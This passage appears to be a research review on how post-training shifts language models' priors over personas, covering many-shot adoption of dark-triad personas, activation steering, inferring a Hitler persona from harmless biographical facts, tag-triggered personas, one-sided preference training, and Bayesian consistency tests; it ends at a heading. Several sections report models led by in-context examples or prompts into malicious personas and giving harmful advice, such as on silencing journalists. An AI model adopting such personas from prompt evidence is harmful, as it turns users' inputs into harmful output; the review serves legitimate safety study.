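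Arora and colleagues built 50 prompts for each evaluation and filled the context window with answered questions. They jointly fitted the answers of a person with the trait and a person without it, so the prior is divided between the two personas.

Instruction tuning lowered the fitted prior of the undesirable persona in all three evaluations. But as examples accumulated, the posterior levelled off at a high value in both versions of the model. Results were similar for a set of harmful requests, where tuning lowered the prior but enough examples could overcome it. Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changes the prior over tasks but leaves the knowledge of each task intact. They suggest this may be because developers still use much less computation for instruction tuning than for pretraining.

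The word "merely" is hard to defend given the other fitted values. Each range for P₊ in the table covers both the persona with the trait and the persona without it.

| Evaluation | K, Base | K, Instruct | P₊, Base | P₊, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 61–62% | 99–100% |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 53–62% | 98–100% |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |

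K is less than half as large in the Instruct model, which alone would suggest that each example counts for less, but P₊ has also risen. According to the fit, if each model were certain of the persona, the base model would match its answers only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the Instruct model would match them almost every time. Training has made both characters' answers much more predictable, so each answer is stronger evidence.

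The speed of the change depends on K · log(P₊/P₋), and the published values do not include P₋. Suppose that in the Machiavellianism evaluation the rival gave the persona's answer 50% of the time in the base model and 5% of the time in the Instruct model. One example would then move the log-odds by 0.034 in the base model and by 0.20 in the Instruct model, about six times as far, despite the lower K. If the Instruct model's rival gave that answer more often, the base model could move further instead. The table shows that more than the prior changed, but not whether the Instruct model learns the persona more slowly from examples.

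Tasks with no persona offer a rough control. On a set of true-or-false statements about well-known people and things, K fell from 0.40 to 0.22, so part of the fall in the personality evaluations may have nothing to do with personas. On a set of logic problems, K rose from 0.03 to 1.54. Changes this large suggest that K reflects much more than the weight a model gives to evidence. K is also hard to estimate when P₊ and P₋ are close together, as they may be in the base model, because many combinations of prior and K produce almost the same flat curve.

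The Bayesian formula is also not clearly the right one to fit. Across the seven instruction-tuned models, its average error was 16.3%, compared with 16.0% for the logistic curve and 16.8% for the power law. In the three personality evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, all the errors were below 2.5%, but a bounded power law with no Bayesian interpretation fit better than the Bayesian formula each time. Arora and colleagues' caution about calling language models Bayesian learners applies equally to the fitted prior, which the better-fitting curves don't contain.

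The comparison covers one pair of models and doesn't separate the changes between Base and Instruct, so it can't show whether the lower prior comes from SFT, preference training or the chat template in which the instruction-tuned models read their examples. It is evidence against the idea that post-training removes undesirable personas, because this Instruct model adopted all three after enough examples.

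### Sudden changes of persona

Bigelow and colleagues used the same three personality evaluations, plus one on moral nihilism and one on the belief that life has no meaning. They gave the models between 0 and 128 examples, averaged the answers over 100 randomly chosen prompts at each number, and repeated the procedure with different strengths of activation steering. To make a steering vector, they subtracted a model's average activations on one set of examples from its average on a contrasting set. They added multiples of this vector to the one layer where it had the greatest effect.

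As the number of examples grew, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly at first, then rapidly around 50%, and levelled off near 100%. Near 50%, a small change in the steering or the number of examples could therefore have a large effect on the model's behaviour.

A sudden change of this kind can happen without a sudden event inside the model, while evidence accumulates at a constant rate. If the log-odds rise in a straight line, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. With R = 2, six examples raise a persona's probability from about 0.2% to 12%, and the next six raise it to almost 90%.

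With steering included, the rule has four fitted parameters for each combination of model and evaluation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rule's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and the correlation for the predicted crossing points was 0.97. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, except that the correlation for Qwen's crossing points was lower, at 0.91.

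These high correlations are fairly easy to reach because much of the data lies on the long plateau near 100%, where any S-shaped curve would fit well. Bigelow and colleagues left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and kept the strengths around them, so most of the predictions filled gaps between strengths rather than extending the curve to longer prompts. They also chose evaluations in which they expected the models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. This excludes any persona that a model does not adopt however many examples it sees, which is where a Bayesian account would be most likely to fail.

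Two further tests go partly beyond this selection. The first used traits that the models already accepted, such as an interest in science, and the correlation was 0.87. The second involved no persona and required the model to learn a new meaning for every label used to classify the sentiment of financial news. The rule again fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed far more examples than it did to adopt a dark persona. This hints that the model draws on a character it already knows when it adopts a dark persona, since just learning to reverse its usual answers should have been about as hard as learning the new labels. However, the sentiment task also had three labels instead of two, which may have made it harder.

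Examples and steering both had less effect on the narcissism evaluation than on the others, and its crossing point came later. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its statements carry a weaker signal about the persona. In Arora and colleagues' study, the same evaluation had the lowest K of the three in both versions of Llama. Because the difference appears both before and after instruction tuning, it probably comes from the statements, so even comparing two personas within one model requires evidence of known strength.

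All the models in this study were post-trained: the Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The fitted prior is therefore the prior after post-training, and the data don't show what it was before. The finding that steering moves only the prior doesn't prove that post-training does the same. That finding also has limits. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% regardless of how many examples the prompt contained, and steering had no clear effect at any strength in one small model, Phi-4-mini.

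The 70-billion-parameter Llama changed persona after only a few examples, much sooner than the smaller models. A lower prior for undesirable personas would make a model switch later, so the larger model either had a higher prior or extracted more evidence from each example. If larger models are better at inferring who is speaking, post-training would have to lower their prior further to make them switch after the same number of examples.

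### Harmless facts about a notorious person

The personality evaluations express the persona's attitudes almost directly. In 2026, researchers tested subtler evidence, using questions about Adolf Hitler's life and first-person answers to them. The answers covered details such as his favourite music, daily habits and birthplace. Each answer was true and harmless, and also fit many other people, so only the combination identified him.

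The researchers put up to 32 of these facts into the context and then asked the model who it was. They also asked unrelated questions that could bring out harmful views. For Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the share of answers that matched Hitler's identity passed 50% after about six facts and was close to 100% after fifteen. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at about 90%. Llama's average score for harmless answers fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five questions about values and other topics, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions. None of the facts mentioned politics or ethics, so the model had inferred who they described and then adopted other parts of his character.

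The identity curve fits Bigelow and colleagues' rule, but the fit alone barely constrains the prior. Suppose the persona's probability is 50% after six facts and 99% after fifteen. If the log-odds follow a straight line, the prior was about 4.5%. If evidence has diminishing returns with α = 0.5, the prior was only about 0.04%. The two curves agree at both measured points but differ about a hundredfold at zero facts, so estimating the prior requires accurate measurements with very few facts.

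The researchers also made the inference depend on formatting. They marked the facts about Hitler with tags and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. The model then answered tagged questions as Hitler almost every time and untagged questions more like the assistant. Swapping the tags reversed the effect. A model can evidently learn from a single prompt to associate a different persona with each format. The chat template may work the same way on a much larger scale.

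Well-known people seem to be easier to infer. Facts about American presidents produced replies connected with a president 40% to 60% of the time. After a single example about the violent version of the Terminator, GPT-4.1 gave a villain's answers 44% of the time, although it had adopted the Hitler persona less readily than Llama had. Lists of old German city names, Israeli dishes or archaic bird names did not change the persona with up to 90 examples, even though fine-tuning on the same lists had broadly changed models' behaviour in earlier research. One explanation is that examples in a prompt can only select a persona that the model already represents well, while fine-tuning can also build one.

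*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) applied the same method to 15 other historical personas and found a much weaker effect. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Herodotus, and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. After 32 facts, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct identified itself as the intended persona in only 50.4% of its answers on average, whereas the same model adopted the Hitler persona almost every time after 15 facts. It adopted the more famous people more often, so the average may combine some personas it adopted fully with others it hardly adopted at all.

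The model could play all 15 personas, since it identified itself as the right person every time a system prompt described one. The difference therefore arises when the model has to infer the persona from facts, either because the less famous personas have a lower prior or because the facts about them are less distinctive. Either could explain the difference even if post-training had not weakened the effect of evidence.

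### The person and the assistant who plays him

A post-trained model can interpret a page of biographical answers as a request for the assistant to play a part, which is a less natural interpretation for a base model. When another researcher put fifteen of the questions and answers into a single user message, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes replied that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone, then gave a neutral answer about the person's era. The original researchers had seen similar behaviour and agreed that persona changes caused by examples in the prompt are largely role-play.

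Hitler and an assistant playing Hitler would give the same facts about his birthplace, so the likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is about 1. More facts rule out the ordinary assistant but do not change the relative odds of the other two. If an assistant playing Hitler sometimes drops the role when asked who it is, the curve levels off below 100% even though every update is correct. This could explain GPT-4.1's plateau at 90% and part of the low average in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues.

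Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They then applied it to false statements that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether, and to false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Biographical facts in the context lowered the probe's truth scores for both kinds, but less for the persona's own beliefs. Neither neutral facts of the same length nor shuffled facts from other personas reproduced this gap.

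So the context changed both the model's choice of words and how it represented statements that none of the facts had mentioned, and the second change depended on the persona. But the model did not come to represent the persona's false beliefs as true. The paper calls role-play "shallow", and this mostly remained so after fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, which moved the persona's beliefs only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. By contrast, in models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice, false claims about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way. A model can therefore have a high posterior for a persona, in the sense that its answers match the persona's, without adopting the persona's beliefs.

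### Evidence against a persona that training has installed

Fine-tuning a model on facts about Hitler imitates post-training on a small scale, with a known target persona. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts, then tried to restore the assistant persona with examples in the prompt, such as an answer saying that an AI has no physical form and so does not wear glasses. After two passes over the training data, the model identified itself as Hitler 71% of the time, and the examples recovered 68% of the lost alignment score. After five passes, it identified itself as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14%.

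The researchers' interpretation is that training has moved the prior too far for the context to reverse. This is reasonable because raising a probability from 71% to 99% adds 3.7 to the log-odds, and it would take more than five examples with R = 2 to cancel that increase. But training might also have reduced the effect of each example, and two recovery rates are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

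In the early stages of training, the first four to eight examples made the model more likely to claim Hitler's identity, although every one pointed to an AI assistant. The researchers suspect that the short question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data and so was itself evidence for the persona. If so, the update could still be Bayesian, but adding up the examples based only on their content would predict a shift in the wrong direction.

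Tags made the effect stronger. In a model that had learned to become Hitler only when a tag appeared, tagged examples of the assistant reduced the rate of the persona from 60% to zero, while untagged examples raised it to 72%. The untagged examples may have confirmed that the assistant speaks when there is no tag, which implies that someone else speaks when there is one. A user who tries to restore an assistant's normal behaviour with examples in the wrong format could therefore make the unwanted persona more likely.

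### Answers to nonsense questions

The evidence can be even less direct than a biography. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Feng and Radmard, 2025) tested whether models could infer a persona from "Yes" and "No" answers to meaningless questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami.

Feng and Radmard first prompted a model to be either a safe adviser or one who gives dangerous advice on a single subject, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had given some advice in that role, they asked it the nonsense questions and recorded the odds of a "Yes". The odds differed slightly between the two advisers, so they picked the questions with the largest differences and paired each with the answer that one adviser was more likely to give than the other. They then copied only these questions and answers into a new conversation and asked for advice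 again.

In most cases, answers collected from the dangerous adviser made dangerous advice more probable than random answers to the same questions did. The questions were identical and in the same order, so only the pattern of "Yes" and "No" could have caused the difference. Each answer contains at most one bit of information, and none is related in meaning to medicine or money.

The effect was clearest in Mistral Small 24B Instruct, where answers collected after one kind of bad advice also influenced advice on other subjects. The model seems to have inferred something general about the adviser rather than just a topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the answers collected after medical advice reliably affected every subject, and financial advice hardly changed.

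Radmard (2025) also found the opposite effect. When the persona prompt was missing but the dangerous advice was still in the conversation, Mistral's answers to the nonsense questions made later advice safer. Radmard suggests that the model reacted to the unexplained bad advice by adopting a defensive persona, which the answers then transmitted. This is possible, but Radmard proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Without an independent way to identify the persona, a change in almost any direction would count as successful transmission.

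The experiment was also designed to detect a faint signal. It used the most informative questions available and measured shifts in the probability of prepared answers, which can change even when the model's actual advice stays the same. The results show that post-trained models can use such evidence, but not that a stray "Yes" in an ordinary conversation makes any practical difference. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes the effect partly to a drive for consistency with the behaviour in the context. A base model should show at least as strong a tendency, since it is trained only to continue documents consistently.

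### What a base model would add

All these experiments on indirect cues tested post-trained models without their matching base models. They refute the strongest version of each worry, that post-training reduces the probability of every other persona to zero or makes models ignore evidence about who is speaking. But without base models to compare, they can't show how much post-training changed the amount of evidence needed. Llama's crossing point was six facts. If its base model crossed after one, post-training made Llama much more resistant, but if the base model needed twenty, post-training made it more responsive.

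A base model might adopt the persona faster or slower than a post-trained one. It initially gives the assistant persona a lower probability, which should make it faster. But it also gives more probability to other sources for a list of personal questions and answers, such as a quiz, a novel or an interview with someone who merely resembles Hitler, and this could slow it down. It may also be worse at answering the test questions, as the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was in the personality evaluations. Its curve would then level off early for reasons unrelated to which persona it had inferred.

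Looking at activations could help with that last problem. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* expresses a model's internal state as a weighted combination of three persona vectors and tracks the weights as the persona's statements accumulate. These weights could change even if the model was poor at turning its inference into an answer. So far, the method has been applied to personas only in instruction-tuned models, and it needs an independent check that the weights behave like probabilities.

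The nonsense questions may offer the best way to measure K directly, because the recorded odds show how much more likely each answer is from one adviser than from the other. Researchers could add up the logarithms of these ratios to predict how far a full Bayesian update would shift the odds between the two advisers. They could then compare that prediction with the actual shift in a base model and in its post-trained version, using plain text for both. If the post-trained model shifted less than its own likelihoods implied but the base model did not, training would have lowered the evidence weight, regardless of its effect on the prior.

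## Personas and perspectives given as instructions

The instruction "answer as an individualist" contains nothing an individualist would have written. A base model can use it only as evidence about what text comes next, while a post-trained model can also follow it as a request.

### Two routes to a stated persona

Suppose an instruction to answer as an individualist is 20 times as likely to precede an individualist's text as anyone else's. If a base model starts with a 5% probability that the writer is an individualist, the instruction raises it to 51%. If post-training has cut that starting probability to 0.05%, the same inference raises it to only 1%. But if the assistant complies with such instructions 95% of the time, about 95% of its answers will still be individualist.

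Success with a stated persona therefore reveals little about how well a model infers personas from text, because the model may be responding as an assistant playing an individualist. Failure is just as ambiguous, because the model may not know what an individualist would say, it may refuse to play the role, or one sentence of instruction may not be enough to change its usual answer.

Base models may fail such tests only because they lack the second route. Clark (2026, *AntiPaSTO*) could not steer the base version of Olmo 3 at all in a small activation-steering experiment, and suggested that the model's lack of instruction following might be the reason.

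### Writing as the user

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tests seven pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on writing the human's next message in a conversation. The models had between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats with AI systems, and two sets of dialogues in which people worked on a task together. The post-trained models received an instruction to simulate the user, while the base models received only the dialogue.

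On Reddit and the AI chats, the base models' messages covered almost the same range as real ones. They scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, a measure that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. The post-trained models scored much lower.

One reason may be that post-trained models treat a persona's listed preferences as instructions to carry out, when a person would treat them as background. In a travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences. One dialogue opened with the other speaker asking how the user was. The real person and the base model just answered the greeting, but the post-trained model added that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 0.9 for people.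 Some of this gap comes from the counting, because base models tended to paraphrase their preferences, which made them harder to detect.

The models differed less in the structure of their conversations. Kang and colleagues compared sequences of three conversational moves, such as requests and pieces of information, with those in human dialogues. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, post-training raised the divergence from 0.330 to 0.346 for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen 3 14B, but lowered it slightly for Qwen 2.5 14B. The lowest divergence, 0.280, came from having a base model propose several messages and a post-trained model choose one. This suggests that a post-trained model can help pick a plausible human reply even though it is worse at writing one.

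The prompts for base models implied a speaker, while those for post-trained models stated one, so some of the gap may come from the role instruction. The experiment can't show how a base model would have responded to the same instruction.

Two other comparisons favour base models as simulators of people. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models give real Reddit text a lower probability than base models of the same size do, in every family tested. It argues that the tuning weakens negative traits most, so a simulated group contains too few people who have them. *SimBench* (2025) measures the distance between a model's predicted answers and a human population's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the population is evenly divided rather than unanimous, a base model's error is about 0.25 lower and an instruction-tuned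 model's is about 0.10 higher. These figures don't show which kind of model is more accurate overall. A base model that spread its answers evenly because it had understood little would also do better when people disagree.

Comparing a model only before and after post-training can also miss changes that happen during training. Dierking and colleagues cite an earlier finding that during instruction tuning, a model first relies more on context that contradicts its memorized facts, then less. They therefore tracked their own models throughout training.

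### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Dierking and colleagues took their questions from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question belongs to one of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and each action represents one end of that dimension. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end, which gave twelve runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work and family.

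At each checkpoint they measured three things:

- The default is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained pole when the prompt names no perspective.
- Steerability is the share on which it follows an instruction to answer from either pole. The prompt describes the pole as a principle that the model must follow without exception.
- Recognition is the share on which it can identify which action matches each pole, when the prompt says that its own preference is irrelevant.

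A question counts as steerable or recognized only if the model gets both poles right. A model that picks the same action regardless of the prompt therefore scores zero, even though it gets one pole right on every question.

The study used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. It calls each starting checkpoint a "base model", but GPT-4.1 mini is a released assistant, and Llama-3.1's high initial score for following instructions suggests it was the instruction-tuned version rather than the pretrained one. The study therefore measures the effect of further, one-sided training, and its results shouldn't be read as a comparison between pretrained models and assistants.

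Before SFT, Llama's default was an even split, averaged over the two poles of each dimension. SFT moved it to 100% for the trained pole. Recognition fell from 76% to 11%, and steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. The results were almost the same for work and family, where the default reached 99% and steerability fell to 1%.

Dierking and colleagues also removed the two actions and asked the model to answer in its own words. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 7. In the table, a default rating of 4 means a balanced answer, and 7 means an answer fully on the trained side. In the last column, 7 means the model fully adopted the opposing side when instructed to, and 4 means its answer was balanced despite the instruction.

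| Training updates | Steerability, multiple choice | Default, own words | Instructed to take the opposing side, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Final | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

Free-form steerability fell later and much less. After 1,314 updates, the model almost never chose the opposing action, but its written answers still leaned towards the opposing side when asked. On GPT-4.1 mini, free-form steerability stayed high until the last two checkpoints.

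### A stronger default or a weaker instruction

An instruction can still affect a model whose steerability is zero. Suppose an instruction moves the log-odds between two actions by 4 towards the action it names, and the model starts out balanced. The model will follow instructions to take either action. If training then moves the default log-odds by 6 towards one action, an instruction to take the other still leaves the log-odds at 2 in favour of the trained action. Steerability drops from 100% to zero because the prior has changed, even though the instruction still moves the log-odds by 4.

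The written answers allow a rough check. The instruction to take the opposing side moved Llama's average answer 2.3 points away from its default before training and 3.2 points in the final models. But the default had also moved further from the opposing end of the scale, which left more room for a change. As a share of the available distance, the effect fell from 76% to 63%. Whether the instruction became weaker thus depends on which of these measures is used. The log-odds of the two actions under each instruction would be a better measure than the share of questions that cross 50%.

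Another weakness of the multiple-choice figures is that training raised the probability of whole sentences, while the test measured the probabilities of the letters A and B. In three of the twelve runs, the final model gave the letters almost no probability, so comparing their probabilities means little. Dierking and colleagues therefore checked the six runs in which the letters kept at least 80% of the probability. Steerability was at most 0.9% in those runs too, so the collapse is real for multiple-choice questions.

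How far this result applies to ordinary post-training is less certain. These runs rewarded one answer to one kind of question, while developers usually train assistants on many kinds of request. If those include requests to argue for other viewpoints, training would directly reward the ability that was lost here. Each setting was also run only once, so the study can't show how much the results vary by chance.

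### RLHF and DPO

DPO on GPT-4.1 mini shows the clearest separation between the default and steerability. The default collapsed almost completely at every strength of training, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 and fell below 25% at β = 20. Two models can therefore have nearly the same default but differ greatly in how well they follow instructions to depart from it, and testing only the default would not reveal the difference.

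RLHF on Llama moved the default more at higher β, as the formula for the RLHF optimum predicts. The model favored the trained pole on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and about 90% at β = 50. Multiple-choice steerability declined during training at every β, and faster at higher values.

In the model's own words, however, the settings with low β ended up among the least steerable, even though a low β means a strong KL penalty, which should keep the model close to where it started. Average steerability towards both sides started at 6.28 on the 7-point scale and fell to 4.31 at β = 10, but only to 5.38 at β = 1,000.

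Dierking and colleagues' method of calculating the penalty may explain this. They rescaled the probabilities of the two permitted answers to sum to one, and applied both the reward and the penalty only to these. The penalty therefore limited changes in the ratio between the two answers but, like the DPO loss, did not constrain anything else the model might write. At β = 10, the two answers together kept only 19% of the probability on average. RLHF with a penalty on complete responses should be less prone to this problem, so these runs may overstate how much it would reduce steerability.

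Disagreement among raters had a surprisingly small effect. When 25% of the training labels favoured the other pole, the default at β = 1,000 was 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, it was 70%. The reward models trained on that split scored the majority's action higher on only about two-thirds of the held-out questions. The 70% may therefore come from a model closely following a reward that often favoured the minority's action, rather than from a slim majority exerting only mild pressure.

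### "Can't" or "won't"

When a model doesn't follow an instruction to take the opposing side, it may be unable to identify that side's action, or it may be able to identify it but still choose the trained action. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures and use the recognition questions to distinguish them. They count a failure as a "won't" if the model recognizes both actions but doesn't follow both instructions, and as a "can't" if it fails at both recognition and instruction following.

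Most failures were of the second kind. Recognition and steerability fell at similar rates, and when recognition failed, the models rarely followed both instructions. On a smaller set of questions, only steering failed.

They then tried to repair recognition directly by running SFT on the final Llama models, using questions about which action matched a stated principle. The training data included the correct answers for both poles but no instructions to adopt either one.

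| Llama-3.1, held-out questions | Before one-sided SFT | After it | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default towards the trained pole | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The models could follow both sides again and mostly kept the default they had learned, though it fell to 74% and 35% in two of the twelve runs. The repair also extended to work and family, which neither round of training had covered.

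### Lost or inaccessible

The rapid recovery suggests that one-sided training did not remove the knowledge but made it harder to use. The written answers also support this, since a model that can argue for the opposing side must have some information about that side's beliefs.

The "can't" label may therefore be too strong. A recognition question shows the same kind of dilemma and the same pair of actions as a training question, so a model that has learned to always pick the trained action from such a pair will fail the recognition test regardless of what it knows. The test rules out a simple refusal to adopt the perspective, but not this habit.

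Recognition doesn't seem to be necessary for steering either. Before training, Llama's steerability was 12 percentage points higher than its recognition, so on at least 12% of questions it followed both instructions without recognizing both actions. The gap was much larger when Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with political survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans held opposing views. The starting model scored 13% on recognition and 46% on steerability. One-sided training then lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so a loss of recognition cannot explain the drop in steerability.

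The repair is also ambiguous, because training on the correct answers could have taught the model something new. On the political questions, recognition training raised recognition to 64% and steerability to 66%, both well above the model's starting levels. At least part of that gain was new learning, even if the model only learned how to handle such questions.

Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over directly from one format to the other without restoring any understanding of the opposing view. They don't claim that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. The written answers, which use a different format, also recovered. Their average score for following instructions towards either side was 6.63, compared with 6.28 before any training. However, this average includes only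 answers that the judge accepted as valid, which were 87% of answers overall but only 21% in one of the twelve runs.

A useful control would repair a model with recognition questions about a different cultural dimension. If steerability recovered just as well, the one-sided training had mainly taught the model to ignore part of the prompt. If it recovered only on the dimension covered by the repair, the model had more likely lost something specific to those values.

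There is some indirect evidence that instruction tuning does not erase the differences between personas. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) separates personas by pruning, which removes connections from the network according to how active they are. On a test of wealth-seeking with Llama 2 13B, its two best methods scored 66.0% and 64.5% on the base model, and 70.5% and 65.0% on the instruction-tuned version. The paper suggests that instruction tuning mainly stabilizes the form of the output, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one trait in one pair of models.

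### Choosing the default mix

Recognition training restores steerability, but the model's default responses still cover a narrow range of perspectives. To address this, Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective for departing from those proportions.

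At the optimum, this method changes only the model's prior over perspectives, meaning how often each one appears. Responses within each perspective keep the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF. For example, if RLHF alone would give one side 99% of the answers, that side ends up with about 91% with an even split as the target and equal weight on the two penalties.

A language model rates the stance of sampled answers, and training compares the pooled ratings from all relevant questions with the target. The model being trained can meet the target by taking one side on some questions and the opposite side on others, without varying its answer to any one question.

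Dierking and colleagues tested the method twice on a Llama 3 model already trained with SFT. Each time, they rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target for another. In the first test, the default on the rewarded dimension rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the default rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. They have not shown that the method preserves steerability.

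### A persona's voice and its values

The tests of steerability measure whether a model takes the requested side, but a model can also adopt a character's name and manner without changing its decisions. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured persona adoption and changes in decisions separately. Their adoption depth score, from 0 to 1, reflects whether a model claims to be the persona and maintains this under pressure, for example when asked to step out of character. Their value drift score reflects how much the persona changes the model's answers to requests and questions that involve harm or morality.

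They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B with four personas: Lord Voldemort, Joseph Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie. They induced each persona with a two-sentence system prompt or with biographical examples in the context. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be Voldemort or Stalin.

GPT-4.1 said it was Voldemort under every method used to give it the persona. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given examples refused to help, while the version given a system prompt offered advice in Voldemort's voice, and the fine-tuned versions also gave advice. Many of the combinations tested showed deep adoption of the persona with little value drift, and none showed high value drift with shallow adoption.

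On GPT-4.1, the system prompt matched or exceeded ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, although fine-tuning changed some of the value-laden answers more. A reader of the post doubted that prompting would match fine-tuning against adversarial questions, and pointed to research that found a large difference. The examples had much less effect on values than the system prompt. This could mean that a post-trained model responds more strongly to a request than to evidence. But the system prompt also names the character, while the examples leave the model to work out who he is and whether to act like him.

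Claude adopted personas much less readily. With the Voldemort system prompt, its adoption depth was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama. It rarely refused the questions about identity and usually answered as itself. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses other personas. That is plausible, but they tested no base models, so differences in pretraining could also contribute.

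A model can role-play a character deeply and still show low value drift. The score counts only changes towards harm, so a model that played Marie Curie perfectly would score close to zero. Refusals are also among the behaviours that developers train most heavily, so a persona might change many of a model's other judgements before it changed those. A study of whether models adopt a persona's values would need characters who disagree with the assistant about harmless things, such as the dilemmas in CDEval.

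The results also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In one early test, Berczi and colleagues used a leading question to ask a fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself as a subordinate aide to the persona. It did so 80% of the time, but never when they asked an open question instead. The scoring and sample size mattered less. GPT-4.1 scored most of the answers, including its own, and most combinations had only eight samples per question, but a second judge model and a larger sample supported the main findings on Voldemort.

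## Whether the updates remain consistent probabilities

A model can move towards the right persona with every example and still not update as a Bayesian would. It might move too far each time, or reach a different answer when the same examples come in a different order. Fitting a Bayesian formula to the learning curve can't rule this out, since non-Bayesian formulas fit about as well. Stricter tests check whether a model's predictions agree with one another. Researchers have mostly run these tests on coin tosses and similar tasks, where they can calculate the right answer.

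### The martingale condition

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely in advance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next toss is heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After three heads in four tosses, this is 4/6. One more toss will raise the prediction to 5/7 if it lands heads, or lower it to 4/7 if it lands tails. Heads has a probability of 4/6 and tails 2/6, so the average of the two future predictions is

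4/6 × 5/7 + 2/6 × 4/7 = 28/42 = 4/6

If updates are consistent, the expected value of the next prediction equals the current prediction. This is called the martingale condition. New evidence can move a prediction either way, but the expected change is zero. For example, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow that a coin will land heads should already be more confident today.

The condition lets researchers test a language model without knowing its prior. They have the model generate more coin tosses, then add these to the context and check whether its average prediction stays the same. It should, because the generated tosses contain no new information about the coin.

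Any model that predicts one token at a time defines a consistent probability distribution over whole texts, even if its predictions drift. The drift means that the model treats later tosses differently from earlier ones, which is wrong for a real coin but might be right for other text. For example, people who make up coin tosses tend to avoid long runs, so position can be relevant to a model's predictions if it gives some probability to the sequence being invented.

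### Wrong priors, overconfidence and forgetting

The martingale condition misses some faults and detects others that have little to do with updating. The table compares four ways of predicting the next toss after three heads and one tail:

- The uniform prior is the rule above.
- The heads-biased prior starts at 80% heads and predicts (heads + 8) / (tosses + 10).
- The overconfident rule updates from the uniform prior correctly but doubles the log-odds when it states its prediction.
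- The forgetful rule starts from the uniform prior but halves the weight of everything it has learned, including the prior, before it adds each new toss.

| Rule | Chance of heads now | After another head | After another tail | Expected next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 66.7% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Heads-biased prior | 78.6% | 80.0% | 73.3% | 78.6% |
| Overconfident | 80.0% | 86.2% | 64.0% | 81.8% |
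| Forgetful, tail came first | 90.6% | 95.3% | 45.3% | 90.6% |
| Forgetful, tail came last | 46.9% | 73.4% | 23.4% | 46.9% |

The heads-biased prior passes the test, as any prior would, and enough real tosses will correct it. The overconfident rule fails, even though the beliefs behind its answers are perfectly Bayesian, because it generates too many heads and then updates on them as evidence. Post-training that only sharpened a model's output could therefore make the model fail the martingale test without damaging its inference.

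The forgetful rule passes the test, even though its prediction is 91% or 47% depending on when the tail came up. Reordering the tosses would reveal this. A model that has collapsed onto a single answer also passes, because its prediction never drifts.

### The martingale test on language models

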